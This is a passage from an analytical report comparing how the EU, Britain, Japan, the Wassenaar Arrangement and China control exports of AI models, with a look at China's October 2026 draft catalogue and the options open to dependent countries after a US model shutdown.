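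American law is stricter than EU law about sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. A laboratory in Munich can generally show controlled software to its Canadian engineer without a license, because the EU has no general deemed-export rule.

Suppose a developer in Paris runs a closed model for a bank in São Paulo. If the bank's login lets it download the weights, the developer has made them available abroad. If the bank can only ask the model questions, it is less clear whether the developer has done so, because the bank can use the model but cannot obtain it. The regulation has no separate provision on hosted software.

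This uncertainty has had little practical effect so far, because Annex I, as updated in November 2025, has no entry for language models or their weights. Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers", but these are machines whose hardware imitates neurons. Other entries cover software specially designed to create or control "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defenses, so a general model that is good at hacking would probably fall outside them.

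An unlisted item can still need a license if the exporter knows, or a national authority tells it, that the item is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an arms-embargoed country. The regulation also covers technical assistance, including advice over the internet. A chatbot's answers might count as advice, but the rule applies only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the provider knows about the weapons or military use.

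Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it in 2023 for chipmaking machines. But the state has to notify the Commission and the other members, so France could hardly act against one developer in secret, as Commerce did with its June letter to Anthropic.

### Britain and Japan

Britain kept the EU's older export rules when it left the bloc and now maintains its own control list. In April 2024 it added quantum computers and some chip technology without waiting for an international agreement. It restricts technology sharing inside the country only in narrow cases, mainly when the person sharing it knows it is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

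Japan's controls on sharing technology depend on a person's residence rather than nationality. A foreigner who works for an employer in Japan, or has lived there for six months, generally counts as a resident. Since 2022 companies have also needed a license to share controlled technology with residents under the strong influence of a foreign government, for example because that government pays much of their income. Under a rule like this, most of Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on Fable in June.

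### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can agree on

The European, British, Japanese and American lists resemble each other because many of their entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. Its members agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a license. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the successor to COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western restrictions on the Soviet bloc. Unlike COCOM members, Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales.

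Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them. The founding document also bars them from directing the arrangement against any state, so they could list a type of chip but not agree to deny it to China. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that could not add new entries to the Wassenaar lists have added similar ones to their own lists in parallel, as the EU did in its November 2025 update.

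An international agreement to control software by its abilities can take years to put into practice. Wassenaar's members adopted entries on intrusion software in 2013, but security researchers objected that the wording covered ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a company in another country. The members added exemptions in 2017, and the United States put its version into force only in March 2022. A rule about language models would be out of date long before such a process ended.

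Wassenaar's members could in principle agree on a training threshold or a common hacking test. But China is not a member, and *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, counts four Chinese models among the five best open-weight ones.

### China's technology catalogue

China has controlled exports of some AI know-how since August 2020, two years before the American chip rules. While American companies were bidding for TikTok, the Chinese government updated its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. It added methods for recommending content to individual users based on data analysis, along with some speech and text technology. ByteDance then needed a Chinese license to sell TikTok with its recommendation algorithm.

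The entry gave the Chinese government a say in the sale of TikTok, which the American government wanted to force. In 2023, China's commerce ministry said that any sale would involve a technology export and need its approval. In September 2025, a Chinese official described a settlement in which TikTok's American business would license the algorithm rather than buy it.

Beijing may also have used the catalogue against a company that moved abroad. Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The newsletter *China AI · 2026-05-02* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026) reports that China's planning agency cited the catalogue in its decision on Manus because the company had developed its core technology in China and had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates. The legal reasoning is uncertain because this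 account is a single secondary source.

### The draft of October 2026

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), assigns 23 of them to AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15. The registration requirement took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control.

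Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the measures that define a restricted model, including more than 10^26 operations of computation, more than two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that models above two trillion parameters face restrictions. By the parameter measure, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would be restricted if Moonshot had not already published it, even though its training used well under 10^26 operations.

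The top-ten criterion is unusual because it adjusts to progress elsewhere. A model drops out of the top ten when enough better ones appear, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models every year. But officials would have to choose a ranking, and developers could not be sure where a model would rank before they finished training it.

Some of the draft's rules depend on training data or use instead of size. The draft would prohibit exporting models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also prohibit exporting agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure and core government work.

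MOFCOM has settled whether giving foreign customers access to a hosted model is an export, which American lawyers still dispute. Its *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of official answers to journalists, explains that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is therefore an export, but letting a foreign customer use it through an API, an app or a website is not, because the customer does not receive the technology.

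| Action | United States | European Union | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sends a closed model's weights to a foreign bank | An export, but a license is necessary only for certain users or uses, or after a BIS letter | An export, but a license is necessary only for certain uses or under a national measure | An export that needs a license if the model is restricted |
| The bank uses the model over the internet | Lawyers dispute whether this is an export | Unclear, but no list entry covers the model | Not an export |
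| The developer publishes the weights | Outside the rules once they are public | Outside the rules once they are public | Automatic license; models already public are exempt |

The automatic license would also cover Chinese companies that install restricted models in their own cloud data centers abroad. A bank in São Paulo could easily use Alibaba's best closed model from Alibaba's data center, but Alibaba would need an ordinary license to install it on the bank's own servers. The bank would lose local installation, its best protection against a later shutdown.

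### Has Beijing limited foreign use?

So far the new rules seem to have delayed very little. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the same state-linked account said AI companies can continue selling as usual. According to the account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, published models and licensed technology to foreign users within a week of the announcement. The account is hardly an independent source, but two major developers did get through the procedure.

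Registration is still valuable to Beijing because the ministry learns who will receive a technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The ministry can also tighten the terms later by reviewing each application instead of granting licenses automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise describes the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of models, even though it is not doing so now.

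MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of the competition with Washington. The timing partly supports both accounts. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes reports in early July that Beijing was considering controls on models, much as the United States had just done. Later that month, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad. But the state-linked account says the work began in the first half of 2026, which ended less than three weeks after the American order, so the order may have strengthened Beijing's interest without causing it.

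China's draft rules would prohibit exports of technology that AI uses to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The American government was worried about similar abilities when it restricted Fable and Mythos. However, the Chinese rules would not restrict hosted access or models that are already public.

### How other countries reacted to the June shutdown

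Woodward and Rogoyski recount that after the shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, argued that the United States had shown allies that it could use access to AI as a foreign policy lever, on its own and with immediate effect worldwide.

Japanese and Chinese developers advertised their models as free of export risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the American defense contractor Palantir also advised customers around the world to use open-weight models and "control their fate". Palantir sells software for running such models, so its advice was partly advertising.

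Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. But both projects chose Qwen in 2025, before Washington restricted any hosted model, so they are not evidence of the June order's effect. Contracts or budgets that governments approved after the order would be evidence of it.

### What can a dependent country control?

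Woodward and Rogoyski class the United States and China as producer states and nearly every other country as a dependent state. According to CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, which they cite, the two producers control about 90% of the computing power for leading AI and developed all 50 of the top-ranked models. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A national data center may end a government's dependence on an American cloud company but not on American chips.

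Even rich countries depend on imported chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, yet it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get chips. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 has now.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states should give up on training leading models. They recommend spending on four things a smaller country can afford.

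| What a state can control | Approximate cost | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic servers that run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and other countries' future models |
| Its data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign providers' willingness to accept its terms |
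| Versions of open-weight models for its own languages and needs | Less than ten million dollars per model | The original developer, whose model may have hidden flaws |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Experts who could earn more abroad |

The first item is fairly cheap. Five servers with eight H100s each have enough memory for one copy of Kimi K3, at one byte per weight. At $300,000 per server, the hardware would cost $1.5 million. At 10% utilization, these 40 chips would produce about 1.6 billion tokens a day, enough for about 160,000 civil servants using 10,000 each. A real system would also need spare machines, electricity and engineers, and it might run more slowly because the model would fill most of the servers' memory. Even with those additions, a small country could probably keep a capable model for its whole government for a few million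 dollars.

But such a model would fall behind quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model can handle much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but they call it "a floor, not parity". A ministry defending its networks against attackers with newer models would still want access to the best ones. They therefore recommend that dependent states also negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbors and fix basic security problems.

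They also advise governments to store the weights of useful open models rather than count on downloading them later, and the Chinese draft makes this advice more persuasive.

### The satellite navigation precedent

For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the risk of losing access was enough to make others pay for systems of their own. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its GLONASS network and Europe launched Galileo, and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in AI, even among allies, because no promise of access is fully credible. Such promises may be even less credible for AI, since private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders and creditors.

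Galileo is good evidence of why governments build alternatives to American systems. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal as earlier ones could, and Europe built Galileo anyway. A promise not to repeat the June shutdown would probably do just as little to reassure other governments.

Galileo is a poorer guide to what those governments can achieve. It began offering services in December 2016, more than a decade after the EU had committed to it, and was still useful because the task had hardly changed. A European language model that took that long would be useless by the time it was released, and its developers would have to replace it every year or so. But Europe can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, whereas it had to build its own satellites. For most countries, the AI equivalent of Galileo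 will probably be a stored copy of an open-weight model, alongside a few expensive national projects.

### Which controls need allies more?

Chip controls depend heavily on a few allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese factories would otherwise buy. AI Central, a newsletter, notes that the Biden administration negotiated parallel controls with both countries. Japan began licensing 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch rules followed in September. In August 2026, a bulletin from a trade office in Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported that Japan had tightened its equipment controls again. Two weeks later, the same office described chipmaking equipment as the focus of American coordination with allies.

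The foreign direct product rule lets Washington threaten foreign companies without their governments' consent, but it works less well without those governments' help. For example, Washington needs Dutch customs officers to inspect a machine in Rotterdam because American officers cannot. It also needs help from countries that only import chips, because their officials have to find out whether servers have disappeared from a data center.

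The United States took Fable offline worldwide without needing help from allies. Allied controls on hosted models would currently add little, since none of the 50 top-ranked models comes from an allied country. Controlling exported weights would require somewhat more help, because allied governments would have to protect the copies on their territory. But the United States would need China's cooperation to keep a dangerous ability from criminals everywhere, because Chinese developers publish models that anyone can use.

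### Which controls damage trust more?

The June order probably damaged allied trust more than any single chip rule. Chip controls usually slow a country's future growth but leave its existing data centers running. The order stopped a service that allied companies and network defenders were already using, within hours and without a published standard. Governments also find a sudden order like this harder to plan for than a quota on next year's chips.

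Chip controls can still do more economic harm. Most customers lost little in the 18 days without Fable, but for as long as the November rule lasts, it could hold up data center investment in the five countries it singles out. Chip controls can also offend allies without taking effect, as the January 2025 framework did by placing most EU members in a lower tier.

Much of the damage in June also came from how Commerce acted. It could have published its criteria, given customers a few weeks to prepare and exempted hospitals and security agencies in allied countries from the start. A model-based control introduced this way would have caused less alarm, but the underlying problem would remain, because a provider can always switch off a hosted model.

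The two kinds of control also reinforce each other. A Brazilian ministry that stores Kimi K3 in case of another shutdown needs chips to run it, and since November exporters have needed an American license to ship advanced chips to Brazil. If the ministry fears both kinds of control, it is safest to buy the servers and download the weights before it needs either.
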